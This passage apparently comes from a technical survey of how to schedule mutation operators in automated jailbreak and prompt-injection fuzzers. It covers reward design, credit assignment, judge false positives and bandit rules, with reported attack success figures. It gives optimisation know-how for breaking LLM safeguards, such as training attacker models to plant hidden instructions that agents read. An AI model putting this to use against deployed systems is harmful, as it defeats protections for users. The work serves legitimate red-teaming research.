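Which operator should get the calls depends on whether A's small gains add up. Suppose prompts start at a score of 0.1 and count as successful from 0.9. If the search keeps each improved prompt and A can improve it again at the same rate, A needs eight improvements, or about 16 calls. B needs about 50 calls to make its one jump, so rewarding the mean gain correctly favors A. But A's gains might stall at 0.5, perhaps because it gets the target to play a role without supplying the forbidden content. A then never produces a failure, and rewarding the largest gain correctly favors B. B is also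 the better choice in a program like GPTFuzzer that discards every prompt short of success, because A's partial gains are lost. A designer can find out which case applies by checking the logs of a pilot run to see whether prompts that A has improved once improve again.

Fialho and colleagues proposed the largest-gain reward in 2008 for operators like B. B's first few trials will probably all score zero, and a scheduler that relies on the mean will then hardly try it again. But the largest gain depends heavily on the length of the window. An operator that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of at least one success in a window of 50 uses, and an 18% chance in a window of ten. A very long window has the same drawback as a very long learning period.

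Their bit-flipping experiments show how much the window can matter. With two operators and fifty offspring per generation, one learned scheduler needed 7,882 generations on average when it used only the latest gain and 6,619 when it used the best of the last 50. An equal mixture of the two operators, which involves no learning, needed 7,329, fewer than the scheduler that used only the latest gain. The longer window was significantly better than the short one, but not significantly better than the equal mixture.

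This reward is also of little use to a red team without a graded score. If the judge's output is only yes or no, the largest gain is 1 for every operator with any success in the window, so a 60% success rate in the window earns the same reward as a 2% rate.

### Ranking results instead of measuring them

All rewards based on the size of a gain assume that gains are comparable. In their work on comparison-based selection, Fialho and colleagues pointed out that the range of possible scores is unknown in advance and that gains tend to shrink as a search nears a solution. Equal gains in a judge's score may also represent different kinds of progress, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 may mean a politer refusal and a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 may mean usable instructions.

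Their alternative was to use ranks. Marmion, Dhaenens and colleagues (2011) explain one version in *The Road to VEGAS*. To score an operator, the program sorts all operators' recent results from best to worst. It then draws a line as it goes down the list, moving up one step for each of that operator's results and across one step for each result from any other operator. The area under the line is the reward. If the sorted results came from A, B, A, A and B, four of a possible six squares lie under A's line, so a randomly chosen result from A beats a randomly chosen result from B two times in three.

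Another version adds up the ranks directly. If $W$ results are in the window and $R_o$ is the set of ranks that operator $o$ holds, its reward is

$$\frac{\sum_{r\in R_o}D^{\,r}(W-r)}{\sum_{r=1}^{W}D^{\,r}(W-r)}.$$

The decay factor $D$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the top places count. In the example above, the window would hold 52 improvements, with B's two in first and second place and A's fifty behind them. A would receive 92% of the reward with no decay ($D=1$) but 24% with $D=0.5$. So ranking removes the dependence on the judge's scale, but the designer still has to decide whether frequent small gains or rare large ones should count for more.

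Ranks are also purely relative. Even if every operator is nearly useless, one still ranks first, so a scheduler that uses only ranks can't distinguish this case from a search that is going well.

### Adding diversity and cost

Compass, a scheme by Maturana and Saubion, rewards operators for the diversity they produce as well as for quality. It places each operator at a point with diversity $d$ on one axis and quality $q$ on the other, and measures how far the point lies in a direction that the designer chooses. In the version that Sharma and colleagues give, this amounts to

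$$\text{reward}=d\cos\theta+q\sin\theta-\text{(the lowest such value among the operators)}.$$

At an angle of 90 degrees the reward depends only on quality, and at zero it depends only on diversity. Sharma and colleagues define quality as the mean gain and diversity as the standard deviation of the gains. That standard deviation is 0.05 for A and about 0.126 for B, and A scores higher than B only at angles above roughly 67 degrees. But the spread of gains is a poor measure of diversity for a red team, since B's two successes could exploit the same weakness. Rewards that compare the prompts or failures directly are more suitable, and they belong with the methods for keeping a search broad.

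Resource use is easier to include. In *Energy-Aware Metaheuristics*, Alba, Harada and Luque (2026) divide an operator's mean gain by the mean energy it uses. They tested this on pairs of operators, one light and one heavy, in three kinds of search, and reached solutions of comparable quality with substantially less energy. They also multiply an operator's priority by $B/(B+E)$, where $B$ is the remaining energy budget and $E$ is the operator's expected energy use, so an operator expected to use the whole remaining budget has its priority halved.

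Alba and colleagues warn that raw averages can overrate operators that occasionally make a large gain and otherwise perform badly. Fialho and colleagues worried that averages can underrate such operators. Both are right about small samples. After 20 calls, operator B's mean is still zero about two times in three. If it has had one success, its mean is 0.045, two and a half times the true value.

For a red team, the cost of an attempt includes running the target and the judge. Suppose these cost 10 cents per attempt, and rewriting the prompt costs 1 cent with one operator and 5 cents with another. The totals are 11 and 15 cents, so the more expensive operator has to succeed about 1.4 times as often to be worth using. If success rates were divided by the rewriting cost alone, it would have to succeed five times as often.

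### The rewards in three red-teaming programs

The simplest of these is in AdversaBench, where Khandelwal averaged the outcomes of each operator's uses, counting a confirmed failure of the target as a success. Two operators averaged 1.00. One reworded the task and was used four times, and the other placed the task in a jailbreak-style frame and was used twice. The remaining three averaged between 0.56 and 0.64 on 11 to 16 uses each.

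Those perfect scores are very weak evidence. Across all operators, 30 of 46 uses succeeded, or 65%. An operator with that success rate would succeed in four uses out of four 18% of the time, and in two out of two 43% of the time. A simple correction is to add ten imaginary uses at the overall rate to each operator's record, which lowers the two perfect scores to 0.75 and 0.71 and barely changes the others. However, a truly excellent operator then takes longer to stand out. AdversaBench also switches to a different rewriting model from the second attempt on a prompt, to get stronger mutations, so operators used mainly on later attempts may get credit for the better rewriter's work.

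*TEMPLATEFUZZ* tests each altered chat template on a set of harmful questions and records the share that succeed. This gives a much finer outcome than a single verdict, but at 50 questions per template, a budget of 4,000 queries would pay for only 80 templates. The program often applies several operators together. If operator $o$ took part in $n$ combinations with success rates $a_1,\dots,a_n$, its reward is

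$$S(o)=c\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j+(1-c)\cdot\text{Acc}(o),$$

where $\text{Acc}(o)$ is the target's accuracy on ordinary questions under the altered templates. The accuracy term is there because some changes to a chat template leave the target producing nonsense. Adding the two terms has an awkward side effect, however. With equal weights, an operator that never succeeds but leaves accuracy at 80% earns 0.4, as much as one with 50% success and 30% accuracy. Multiplying the two terms would give the useless operator nothing.

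*No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate reward, designed for SEFZ. SEFZ tests *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that prepare an AI agent for a particular job, such as managing documents. It sends ordinary requests, not attacks, and looks for cases where the agent breaks the skill's own rules, such as a rule to ask for confirmation before deleting anything. SEFZ records the agent's actions as a graph and translates each rule into a forbidden path. For the confirmation rule, that path runs from a user's request to a deletion with no confirmation in between.

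The score for each rule has three milestones:

$$\rho=\tfrac{1}{3}(m_s+m_d+m_v).$$

Here $m_s$ is 1 if the starting point of the forbidden path appears in the record, $m_d$ is 1 if the end point appears as well, and $m_v$ is 1 if an unguarded path connects them. An agent that receives a request and deletes nothing scores one third. If it asks and then deletes, it scores two thirds, and if it deletes without asking, it scores 1. The reward is 0.7 times the agent's highest score on any rule plus 0.3 times a measure of how novel its behaviour was.

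SEFZ also gives a bonus of 50 for the first violation and 10 for repeats. Taken at face value, these numbers make a first violation worth more than 100 near misses that show nothing new, so the graded part of the reward matters mostly before the first success. SEFZ's bandit updates assume rewards between 0 and 1, so anyone copying the design would have to rescale the bonus or handle it separately.

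### Sharing credit when operators work in sequence

Several operators often contribute to a successful prompt, but SEFZ and AdversaBench credit only the last one they applied. One of Khandelwal's prompts took five attempts: a misleading detail, a change of role, and then three rounds of added constraints. The last round receives a reward of 1 and the four earlier steps receive 0, even if they made its success possible.

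Khandelwal also looked at which operators followed one another and found three pairs that succeeded every time. One of these pairs ends with the jailbreak-style frame, which the program used only twice, so that pair was tried at most twice. Treating pairs as operators also requires many more trials. Ten operators form 100 ordered pairs, and telling a 2% success rate from a 10% one takes 130 calls per pair, so testing them all would take 13,000 calls.

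*TEMPLATEFUZZ* gives every operator in a combination full credit, so useless operators gain credit from good ones. Suppose a program includes each of five operators with a probability of one half, and one of them raises the success rate from 10% to 50% while the others do nothing. The good operator averages 50% and each of the others 30%. If the program then chooses operators in proportion to these scores, the four useless ones receive 71% of the choices. The program can correct this by subtracting from each operator's score the average success rate of the combinations that did not include it. The good operator then scores 40 points and the others zero. This works only while the program chooses combinations at random, because if it starts to pair high-scoring operators, it can no longer separate their effects.

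Passing credit back to earlier steps is the oldest approach. Whitacre, Pham and Sarker (2006), in *Credit Assignment in Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithms*, developed Davis's idea into a detailed scheme. Each use $e$ of an operator earns credit from the surviving candidates that descend from it:

$$\text{credit}(e)=\sum_{c}0.5^{\,x(c,e)},$$

where $x(c,e)$ is the number of steps between that use and the surviving candidate $c$. The credit halves with each step because chance plays a part at every one, and it stops after six. If an operator combines two parents, only the parent more similar to the offspring passes credit back. The program recalculates the credit in every generation and keeps the highest value, so an operator doesn't lose credit when its descendants later die out.

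They added a rule against what they call hitchhiking. If all of a step's surviving descendants came through just one of its offspring, the step gets no credit, because that offspring's operator may deserve all of it. For example, if a rewording leads only to a translation, and the translation leads to a dozen successful prompts, only the translation receives credit. In a prompt search that builds a single chain, every earlier step has only one offspring, so none of them would receive credit under this rule.

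Whitacre and colleagues compared eight adaptive designs on ten problems, and credit through descendants improved performance more than anything else they varied. Much of this effect comes from an uneven comparison. Half of the designs rewarded only exceptional results. When those designs used direct credit, which recorded only whether a candidate had survived, the two possible values left no way for a result to count as exceptional, so the operator probabilities never adapted. The factorial analysis implies that among the designs that used averages, the advantage of credit through descendants was only about a third as large. Fialho and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues did not reward ancestors in their methods, citing an earlier finding that doing so sometimes makes results worse.

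A red team can also measure each operator's contribution directly by leaving out one operator at a time and rerunning the prompt. For a chain of four operators with five repeats each, this takes 20 extra queries per success. At one success per 100 queries, that adds 20% to the query budget, which may be acceptable in a pilot.

### When an operator meets easier behaviours

Suppose two operators each succeed on 50% of attempts at easy behaviours and 2% of attempts at hard ones. If the first is used on easy behaviours in 80% of its calls and the second in 20%, their overall success rates are 40% and 12%. A scheduler would strongly favour the first operator even though the two are equally good. Chance can cause such an imbalance in a short search. It can also arise in a program that drops behaviours once it has broken them, because the operators it tries early are used on the easy ones.

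In Khandelwal's results, the operator that adds a misleading detail averaged 1.00 on reasoning and tool-use tasks but 0.33 on instruction-following, so its overall average depends mostly on which tasks it received. AdversaBench avoids this by keeping separate records for each category, but with five operators and three categories, its 46 uses are split among 15 records, or only about three uses per record.

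A cheaper correction is to subtract the usual success rate for the behaviour:

$$\text{reward}=y-\hat b,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\hat b$ is the success rate of all other attempts on the same behaviour. Success on a behaviour that breaks 90% of the time earns 0.1, and success on one that breaks 2% of the time earns 0.98. An average operator earns zero in the long run whatever mix it meets. The difficulty is estimating $\hat b$ from the twenty or so attempts that a typical budget allows per behaviour. Designers can reduce the noise by grouping similar behaviours, or by assigning operators to behaviours at random in equal numbers during a pilot, at the cost of giving weak operators as many calls as strong ones.

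SEFZ accounts for easy goals when it chooses starting requests, by more often picking those related to rules it has not come close to breaking. Its reward, however, uses the highest score among all the rules. If nearly every request breaks one badly written rule, every operator receives the full score for proximity, and the reward doesn't distinguish the operators that made progress on a harder rule.

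### When every attempt fails

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, studied the extreme case of missing rewards in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. They trained a language model to write these instructions. For each task, the model makes $K$ attempts, and training strengthens those that did better than the group's average. This is the same correction for difficulty as subtracting $\hat b$. If every attempt in a group fails, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the group. The same is true if every attempt succeeds. When each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the probability that a group is informative is

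$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K,$$

averaged over the tasks. With ten attempts per group, this is 99.8% at a success rate of 50%, 9.6% at 1%, and only 1% at 0.1%.

The attacker never succeeded when the researchers trained it directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, so they trained it on easier targets first. After training on GPT-5-nano and then Luna, it broke 87.5% of the test cases on Luna within ten attempts. Starting on GPT-4o-mini instead gave only 1.4%, so an easier target is not enough by itself. Terra required two intermediate steps. The attacker broke 45.0% of cases after training on GPT-5-nano, Luna and then Terra, but 1.6% without the Luna stage. The researchers' practical test before each stage is whether the current attacker already succeeds at least occasionally against the next target.

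A scheduler faces the same problem when none of its operators has succeeded. It can also use rewards from an easier target, but it gains less from them. The attacker model learns to write better prompts from these rewards, whereas a scheduler only learns how to rank fixed operators, and the ranking may be different on the harder target. If some operators succeed on the harder target, running them all briefly on both targets would show whether the rankings agree. If none does, results from the easier target can guide the first few hundred calls but should count for little after that.

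Another option is to count rare successes more heavily. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, found that ordinary training on sparse rewards led an attacker model to repeat the few prompts that had worked, until it stopped exploring. They kept its output varied by adding a reward for randomness whenever randomness fell too low, and they multiplied the learning signal from successes by up to five when successes were scarce. This helped against strong defences that sometimes failed. But PISmith never succeeded when trained directly against Luna and Terra, because the extra weight has no effect when there are no successes. If the judge makes mistakes, the extra weight also amplifies false successes.

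Li and colleagues chose graded rewards for SEFZ because almost all of its runs end without a violation. But partial scores help only if they predict success. In SEFZ, a request scores two thirds when the agent correctly asks for confirmation before deleting something. If the skill's safeguard is sound, operators can receive that score indefinitely without getting closer to a violation. Li and colleagues removed several parts of their program to test them, but never replaced the graded reward with a yes-or-no one, so its contribution is unknown. A red team can test its own partial scores by checking whether high-scoring prompts produce more successes after further changes.

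### False credit from the judge

Let $p$ be an operator's true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge catches, and $e$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags a share

$$f=pt+(1-p)e$$

of the operator's calls. For an operator with 1% true success and a judge that catches 90% of successes with a 2% false-positive rate, this comes to about 2.9% of calls. Only 31% of those flags are real, much as with GPTFuzzer's judge.

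If the judge made mistakes equally often for every operator, the better operators would still tend to score higher, but a scheduler would need more calls to find them. Error rates that differ between operators are a greater danger. An operator that never succeeds but has a 10% false-positive rate is flagged in 10% of calls, and a scheduler would favor it by more than three to one. Role-play could easily have a high false-positive rate because it may produce alarming fiction with no harmful information, and so could translation into a language that the judge handles poorly. The largest-gain reward makes this problem worse. Over 50 uses, the useless operator has a 99.5% chance of at least one false success, and one is enough for full credit.

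The obvious remedy is to require several judges to agree. If their errors are independent, the two operators compare as follows.

| Judges that must agree | Flagged, 1% true success and 2% false positives | Flagged, no true success and 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.9% | 10% |
| Two | 0.85% | 1.0% |
| Three | 0.73% | 0.1% |

Even with two independent judges, the useless operator still comes out slightly ahead. Three judges correct the order, but they require three times as many judgments as one and miss 27% of real successes. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because the same responses may well mislead different language models. Khandelwal's judges agreed on 80 to 87% of prompts, but this offers little reassurance because each reported a failure for at least 90% of prompts, and judges voting independently at those rates would have agreed about as often.

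*TEMPLATEFUZZ* uses a judge that looks for characteristic phrases and is cheaper than a model-based one. Its developers had people review the cases where the two judges disagreed, and added phrases until they agreed more than 90% of the time. On a robust target where only 1% of responses are real successes, a judge that never flags anything would agree with a perfect judge 99% of the time, so agreement above 90% provides little assurance there. A judge that treats agreeable phrases as signs of compliance may also overrate any operator that changes how responses begin.

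SEFZ uses a program rather than a model to reach the verdict. The program searches the recorded actions for forbidden paths and always reaches the same verdict on the same record. However, a language model still labels the actions and can mislabel them. SEFZ runs each request three times and merges the records, which helps it find violations that happen only sometimes. But if labelling errors produced a false violation in 2% of runs, about 5.9% of requests would have at least one.

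Designers can also correct the measured rates. Rearranging the formula above gives $p=(f-e)/(t-e)$, which recovers the first operator's true success rate of 1%. But applying the first operator's 2% false-positive rate to the useless operator gives an estimated success rate of 9.1%, so the correction needs a separate error rate for each operator. Distinguishing a 10% false-positive rate from a 2% one takes about 130 hand-labelled harmless responses per operator.

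Checking only flagged responses takes much less work. Among 20 flagged responses from the first operator, a person should find about six real successes, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a thousand. The useless operator will have none. Collecting 20 flags takes about 700 calls at the first operator's rate, so with five operators and 4,000 queries, a team could check each operator once. It should do this before the scheduler has shifted most of the query budget to the operator with the most flags.

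## Choosing the rule that picks the next operator

Selection rules differ in how strongly they favour the operator with the best record so far and in how quickly they discount old results.

Suppose a red team has five operators. Role-play framing has an estimated success rate of 10%, and translation, rephrasing, merging and shortening have 2% each. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. Where a rule allows it, the team sets a *floor probability* of 5%, so that each operator receives at least 5% of calls. Choosing operators at random succeeds in 3.6% of calls.

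### Sharing calls in proportion to success

*Probability matching* is roulette-wheel selection, in proportion to estimated rewards, with a floor added. After each call, the scheduler updates the estimate $q_i$ of the operator it used, and then recalculates every operator's probability $P_i$:

$$q_i\leftarrow q_i+\alpha(r-q_i),\qquad P_i=P_{\min}+(1-KP_{\min})\frac{q_i}{\sum_k q_k}.$$

$r$ is the reward, $K$ is the number of operators and $P_{\min}$ is the floor. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old results lose weight. In the example, the floors take up 25% of the calls, and role-play gets 10/18 of the rest on top of its own floor, for a total of 46.7%. The search then succeeds in 5.7% of calls.

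The four weak operators keep more than half of the calls however long the search runs. The rule does even worse when the operators are close. Thierens's *An Adaptive Pursuit Strategy for Allocating Operator Probabilities* gives an example in which one operator always earns a reward of 10 and the other always earns 9. With a floor of 10%, the better one should get 90% of the calls, but probability matching gives it 52%. The leader's share also shrinks as the number of weak operators grows. With no floor and twenty operators at 2% instead of four, role-play would get only 20% of the calls.

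The learning rate needs care when successes are rare. Thierens got good results with rates between 0.5 and 0.8, but the simulation returned a graded reward for every call. In the example, a rate of 0.8 would cut role-play's estimate from 10% to 2% after a single failure, and role-play fails nine times in ten. A rate of 0.02 is more sensible, but then the starting estimates matter. Thierens starts every operator at 1, and at a rate of 0.02 an operator that succeeds 2% of the time would still have an estimate of about 7% after 150 calls. A red team would do better to start from the average success rate in a pilot.

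### Concentrating calls on the leader

Thierens proposed *adaptive pursuit* to fix the problem with close operators. It keeps the same estimates, but after each call it moves the probability of the current leader toward a maximum and all the others toward the floor:

$$P_{\text{leader}}\leftarrow P_{\text{leader}}+\beta(P_{\max}-P_{\text{leader}}),\qquad P_i\leftarrow P_i+\beta(P_{\min}-P_i).$$

The maximum is what remains after every other operator has received its floor, or 80% in the example. Role-play eventually gets that share, and the search succeeds in 8.4% of calls. The second learning rate, $\beta$, sets how fast the leading operator's share rises toward the maximum. At 0.1, ten updates with role-play in the lead raise its share from 20% to 59%, even if none of those ten calls succeeds. The rule therefore typically fails by shifting calls to an operator that got lucky early.

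Thierens tested both rules on five simulated operators whose average rewards ranged from 1 to 5 and were randomly reassigned among them every 200 steps. With a 10% floor on each operator's probability, adaptive pursuit can average at most 4 per step and probability matching 3.33. With their best settings, the two rules averaged 3.96 and 3.33, so the floor lowered adaptive pursuit's average much more than the changes in rewards did. When DaCosta and colleagues tuned the floor on a similar simulation, the best values were mostly between zero and 3%. They suggest that this was because the rewards changed too quickly for any operator's probability to reach zero. Removing the floor is riskier in a prompt search, where an operator can easily go 50 calls without a success.

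*Epsilon-greedy* selection is simpler than adaptive pursuit and gets nearly the same result. It picks an operator at random for a share $\varepsilon$ of the calls and uses the leading operator for the rest. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, each weak operator gets 5% of the calls and role-play gets 80%, the same shares as under adaptive pursuit once its probabilities have settled. Khandelwal's setting of $\varepsilon=0.2$ would give role-play 84% of the calls and produce a success rate of 8.7%. However, the random share never shrinks, and it is split equally between promising operators and those that have failed hundreds of times. Reducing $\varepsilon$ during the search wastes fewer calls on failed operators but slows the response to later changes.

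### Giving uncertain operators a bonus

*Upper confidence bound* rules add a bonus to the average of any operator with few trials. The standard version, UCB1, picks the operator with the highest value of

$$\hat p_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the operator's average reward, $n_i$ is the number of times the search has used it, and $N$ is the total number of calls. The bonus shrinks as an operator gets more trials and grows slowly while it waits.

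UCB1 explores far too much when successes are rare. If each operator's observed success rate matches its true rate, role-play gets about 1,840 of the first 4,000 calls (46%) and each weak operator gets about 540. The overall success rate is then 5.7%, no better than probability matching. After 540 calls, a weak operator's exploration bonus is still about 17.5 percentage points, although role-play's success rate is only 8 points higher. Replacing the 2 under the square root with 0.1 would raise role-play's share to about 91% and the overall success rate to about 9%, but the right constant depends on success rates that the team doesn't know yet.

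DaCosta and colleagues list versions that use the observed variance of each operator's rewards instead. For an operator that succeeds 2% of the time, replacing the 2 in the bonus with the variance shrinks the bonus to about a tenth of its size. An operator with no successes has a variance of zero and would get no bonus, so these versions need a minimum variance.

UCB rules have two other practical drawbacks. The first is that they pick the same operator until a new result arrives, which is awkward for a red team that sends queries in parallel. *Operator Selection using Improved Dynamic Multi-Armed Bandit* raises this problem for bandit methods that update after every call, and also warns of positive feedback, in which early rewards lead to more use, which leads to more rewards. The second drawback, which di Tollo and colleagues point out, is that an operator added partway through must catch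 up with the trial counts of the rest. In the example, UCB1 would give a new operator with a 2% success rate about 540 calls almost in a row. Di Tollo and colleagues cite a variant that avoids this by basing the bonus on how long an operator has been idle.

*Thompson sampling* explores by drawing a random value from each operator's range of plausible success rates and giving the next call to the operator with the highest draw. Each range is a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, that both start at 1. A success adds 1 to $a$ and a failure adds 1 to $b$, so the curve narrows as results accumulate. If each operator has had 100 calls, with ten successes for role-play and two for each of the others, any given weak operator draws higher than role-play only about 1.1% of the time, and role-play gets roughly 95% of the next calls. Thompson sampling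 has no bonus to tune, and because the draws are random, parallel queries can use different operators.

With a long history, however, the curves become so narrow that weak operators almost never win. Sun and Li (2020), in *Adaptive Operator Selection Based on Dynamic Thompson Sampling for MOEA/D*, limit the history with a cap $C$. Once $a+b$ reaches the cap, each update becomes

$$a\leftarrow(a+r)\frac{C}{C+1},\qquad b\leftarrow(b+1-r)\frac{C}{C+1}.$$

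The total stays at $C$, so older results gradually lose weight and the curve never gets too narrow. With a cap of 50 and records that match the true rates, role-play gets about 90% of the calls and the search has a success rate of 9.2%. Sun and Li report better results than four other algorithms on 19 optimisation problems. None of the four was their own algorithm without the cap, so it is unclear how much the cap contributed.

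### When the best operator changes

Operators can lose value gradually, as the search advances to harder behaviours, or suddenly, when someone changes the target. Goel and colleagues retrained Google's Gemma 7B on 1,171 prompts that had broken it, each paired with a safe response. Before the retraining, their templates together broke the model on all 100 questions in a separate test set, and afterwards on 35. The best single template fell from 75 questions to 16. These figures are for finished templates, so they don't show whether the ranking of the operators changed.

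Suppose that after 2,000 calls an update to the target lowers role-play's success rate from 10% to 2% and raises translation's from 2% to 10%. An epsilon-greedy scheduler that averages its whole history needs another 2,000 calls to stop favoring role-play, because only then does each operator have as many calls after the update as before it, which brings both averages to 6%. In general, such a scheduler needs as many calls after a change as it made before it.

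The table compares the rules, assuming that estimates match the true rates before the update and then follow their average path. Probability matching and adaptive pursuit use $\alpha=0.02$ and a 5% floor, and epsilon-greedy uses $\varepsilon=0.25$.

| Rule | Role-play's share before the update | Success rate before the update | Calls until translation gets more calls than role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
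| Random choice | 20% | 3.6% | does not adapt |
| Probability matching | 46.7% | 5.7% | about 125 |
| Adaptive pursuit | 80% | 8.4% | about 130 |
| Epsilon-greedy, whole history | 80% | 8.4% | 2,000 |
| UCB1, whole history | 38% | 5.0% | almost at once |
| Thompson sampling, cap of 50 | 90% | 9.2% | about 120 |

The three rules that give less weight to older results take almost the same time to respond, although they divide the calls very differently. How quickly a rule discounts older results matters more here than how it uses its estimates to choose an operator. UCB1 responds so quickly only because it had never settled on role-play.

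Individual runs will vary a lot because adaptive pursuit calls translation only six or seven times in the first 130 calls after the update, and in about half of runs none of those calls succeeds. The leader changes mainly because role-play's estimate drops sharply. If role-play had stayed at 10% while translation rose to 20%, adaptive pursuit would have taken about 580 calls to switch, and with no floor it might never have switched.

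### Restarting when rewards fall

Another approach is to keep a long memory and erase it when something changes. Hartland, Baskiotis and colleagues, in *Change Point Detection and Meta-Bandits for Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, used the Page-Hinkley test for this in work motivated by website optimisation, and DaCosta and colleagues brought it to operator selection. For each operator, the test keeps a running sum of how far rewards have been above or below their average:

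$$m_t=\sum_{\ell=1}^{t}(r_\ell-\bar r_\ell+\delta),\qquad\text{restart if}\quad\max_{\ell\le t}m_\ell-m_t>\lambda.$$

The tolerance $\delta$ makes the sum drift upward while the operator performs as usual. If the operator's rewards drop well below their average, the sum falls. Once the sum is more than $\lambda$ below its peak, the scheduler clears the records of all operators and starts UCB1 again. DaCosta and colleagues' step-by-step listing of the algorithm swaps the average and the reward, which would detect rises instead of falls, so anyone copying it should check the sign.

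In the example, with a tolerance of 0.04, the sum rises by an average of 0.04 per role-play call before the update and falls by an average of 0.04 per call after it. With $\lambda=4$, the test takes about 100 role-play calls to detect the change, or 125 calls in all if role-play gets 80% of them. False alarms occur about once every 4,000 role-play calls. Halving $\lambda$ halves the delay but raises the false alarm rate to about one every 260 role-play calls.

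A restart also discards the scheduler's records of operators that the update did not affect. If a new defence halves every operator's success rate, the ranking stays the same, but the test may still trigger a restart. Because the test detects only falls in success rate, it misses a neglected operator that has improved.

DaCosta and colleagues compared the rules on simulated operators that swapped rewards ten times per run. When every call returned a graded reward and 200 steps passed between swaps, the restarting bandit chose the best operator in 92 to 94% of steps. The better of two plain UCB versions did so in 84%, adaptive pursuit in 75% and probability matching in 34%. With yes-or-no rewards, where the best operator succeeded half the time, the restarting bandit did worst, choosing the best operator in 38 to 41% of steps, compared with 52% for plain UCB, 48% for adaptive pursuit and 43%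 for probability matching.

In a third test, every operator earned a reward in only 10% of calls, and the size of that reward differed between operators. No rule picked the best operator in more than 29% of steps, compared with 20% for random choice. Prompt searches on well-defended targets are probably closest to this case. DaCosta and colleagues also tuned each rule's settings separately for every scenario, which a red team with one query budget can't do.

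A red team can often detect an update with less effort by checking the model's version number or regularly resending 20 prompts that used to work. If such prompts normally succeed 80% of the time when resent and an update lowers that to 30%, the number of successes falls from about 16 to about 6. This is much easier to see than a fall from 10% to 2% in an operator's success rate.

### How much to remember

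The simplest limited memory is a sliding window that keeps each operator's last $W$ results. The next table shows the tradeoff for the same update when role-play gets 80% of the calls and translation gets 5%. The last column gives the chance that at least one weak operator has more successes in its window than role-play when nothing has changed.

| Results kept per operator | Average calls until translation overtakes role-play | Chance of a wrong leader before the update |
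|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 17% |
| 50 | 59 | 6% |
| 200 | 235 | under 0.1% |

If the target changes once in 4,000 calls, a window of 200 results per operator is better than one of 20, because a delay of 235 calls does less harm than following the wrong operator a sixth of the time. If the target changes every 300 calls, the longer window is out of date for most of the search. The best length also depends on the success rates, as Lissovoi and colleagues' learning periods did. If every rate in the example were five times lower, a window would need about five times as many results to be equally reliable.

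If each operator has its own window of recent results, the windows of rarely used operators go out of date. If translation gets 5% of all calls, filling its window of 50 results takes 1,000 calls across all operators. A single window over the last 1,000 calls of all operators drops old results on time, but leaves little evidence about operators with few recent calls. This shared window therefore needs either a minimum share of calls for each operator or a rule that prioritizes operators missing from the window.

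### When the choice should depend on the prompt

Suppose role-play succeeds on 10% of attempts at one half of the behaviours and 2% at the other half, and translation does the reverse. Both average 6%, so a scheduler that keeps a single record per operator can't do better than 6%. One with separate records for each half can reach nearly 10%. But if role-play were best on both halves, separate records would halve the evidence behind each estimate without improving the choice. The choice of operator should depend on the behaviour or prompt when the ranking of operators differs between behaviours or prompts, not just when some are harder than others.

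The most direct method is to restart the selection rule for each goal. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers* (Deng, Xia and colleagues, 2022) does this when testing functions in machine-learning libraries. Its operators blank out part of a program and have a language model fill the gap. Thompson sampling picks the operator, counting each new program that runs as a success, and restarts for every function because the best operator may differ between functions. Restarting is practical when the tests run on the team's own machines, but a red team with five operators and 20 queries per behaviour would get an average of four results per operator before discarding them.

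Goel and colleagues' program, TurboFuzzLLM, keeps separate records for each original template in a Q-learning table. After it has applied operator $m$ to a template descended from original $s$, it updates the entry

$$Q(s,m)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,m)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_a Q(s,a)\right),$$

where $r$ is the new template's success rate, the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.4 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.1. Q-learning normally uses the last term to plan ahead, since an action may lead to a situation with better options. Here the original template never changes, so the term adds the same amount to every operator's long-run value. The scheduler is in effect a separate bandit for each original template.

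TurboFuzzLLM picks an operator at random with a probability that starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% of its current value at each step, to a minimum of 0.2. If it shrinks after every choice, it reaches the minimum after 16 choices, an average of fewer than two for each of the eleven operators. The rest of the time, the program picks an operator with probability proportional to its table entry. Sharma and colleagues treat estimating an operator's quality and choosing the operator as separate components. The distinction matters here because TurboFuzzLLM estimates quality with Q-learning but chooses mostly by probability matching, and so shares that method's weakness. In the five-operator example, role-play would get about 42% of the calls, and the search would succeed in 5.3% of all calls.

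The table is also large for the number of queries available. With GPTFuzzer's 77 templates as originals, it would have 847 entries. At the start of a run on 200 questions, the program abandons a new template after 20 failures in a row, so if every template failed, 4,000 queries would allow only 200 operator choices. A simpler part of the program, which needs no learning, also makes the choice depend on the prompt. Before each choice, it rules out operators that would repeat something the template already contains.

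*Contextual bandits* share evidence between situations instead of keeping a separate record for each. The designer describes every possible choice with a list of features $x$, such as the type of operator, the kind of behaviour and the length of the prompt. A common version assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features and picks the choice with the highest value of

$$\hat\theta^{\top}x+c\sqrt{x^{\top}V^{-1}x},\qquad V=I+\sum_j x_jx_j^{\top}.$$

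The first term is the predicted reward. Its weights $\hat\theta$ are fitted to all earlier calls, so an operator that the search has never used can still get a sensible estimate from similar operators. The second term is an uncertainty bonus, which is large when few earlier calls had similar features. In this term, $I$ is the identity matrix, the sum runs over earlier calls, and $c$ sets the amount of exploration.

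The features must let the ranking of operators differ between kinds of behaviour. If the model contains only one number for each operator and one for each kind of behaviour, it ranks the operators identically for every behaviour, so the context doesn't help to choose between them. With 40 operators and ten kinds of behaviour, a full table needs 400 estimates, and 4,000 calls provide an average of ten for each. If the operators fall into five families, a model with one number per operator and one per combination of family and behaviour needs only 90 estimates.

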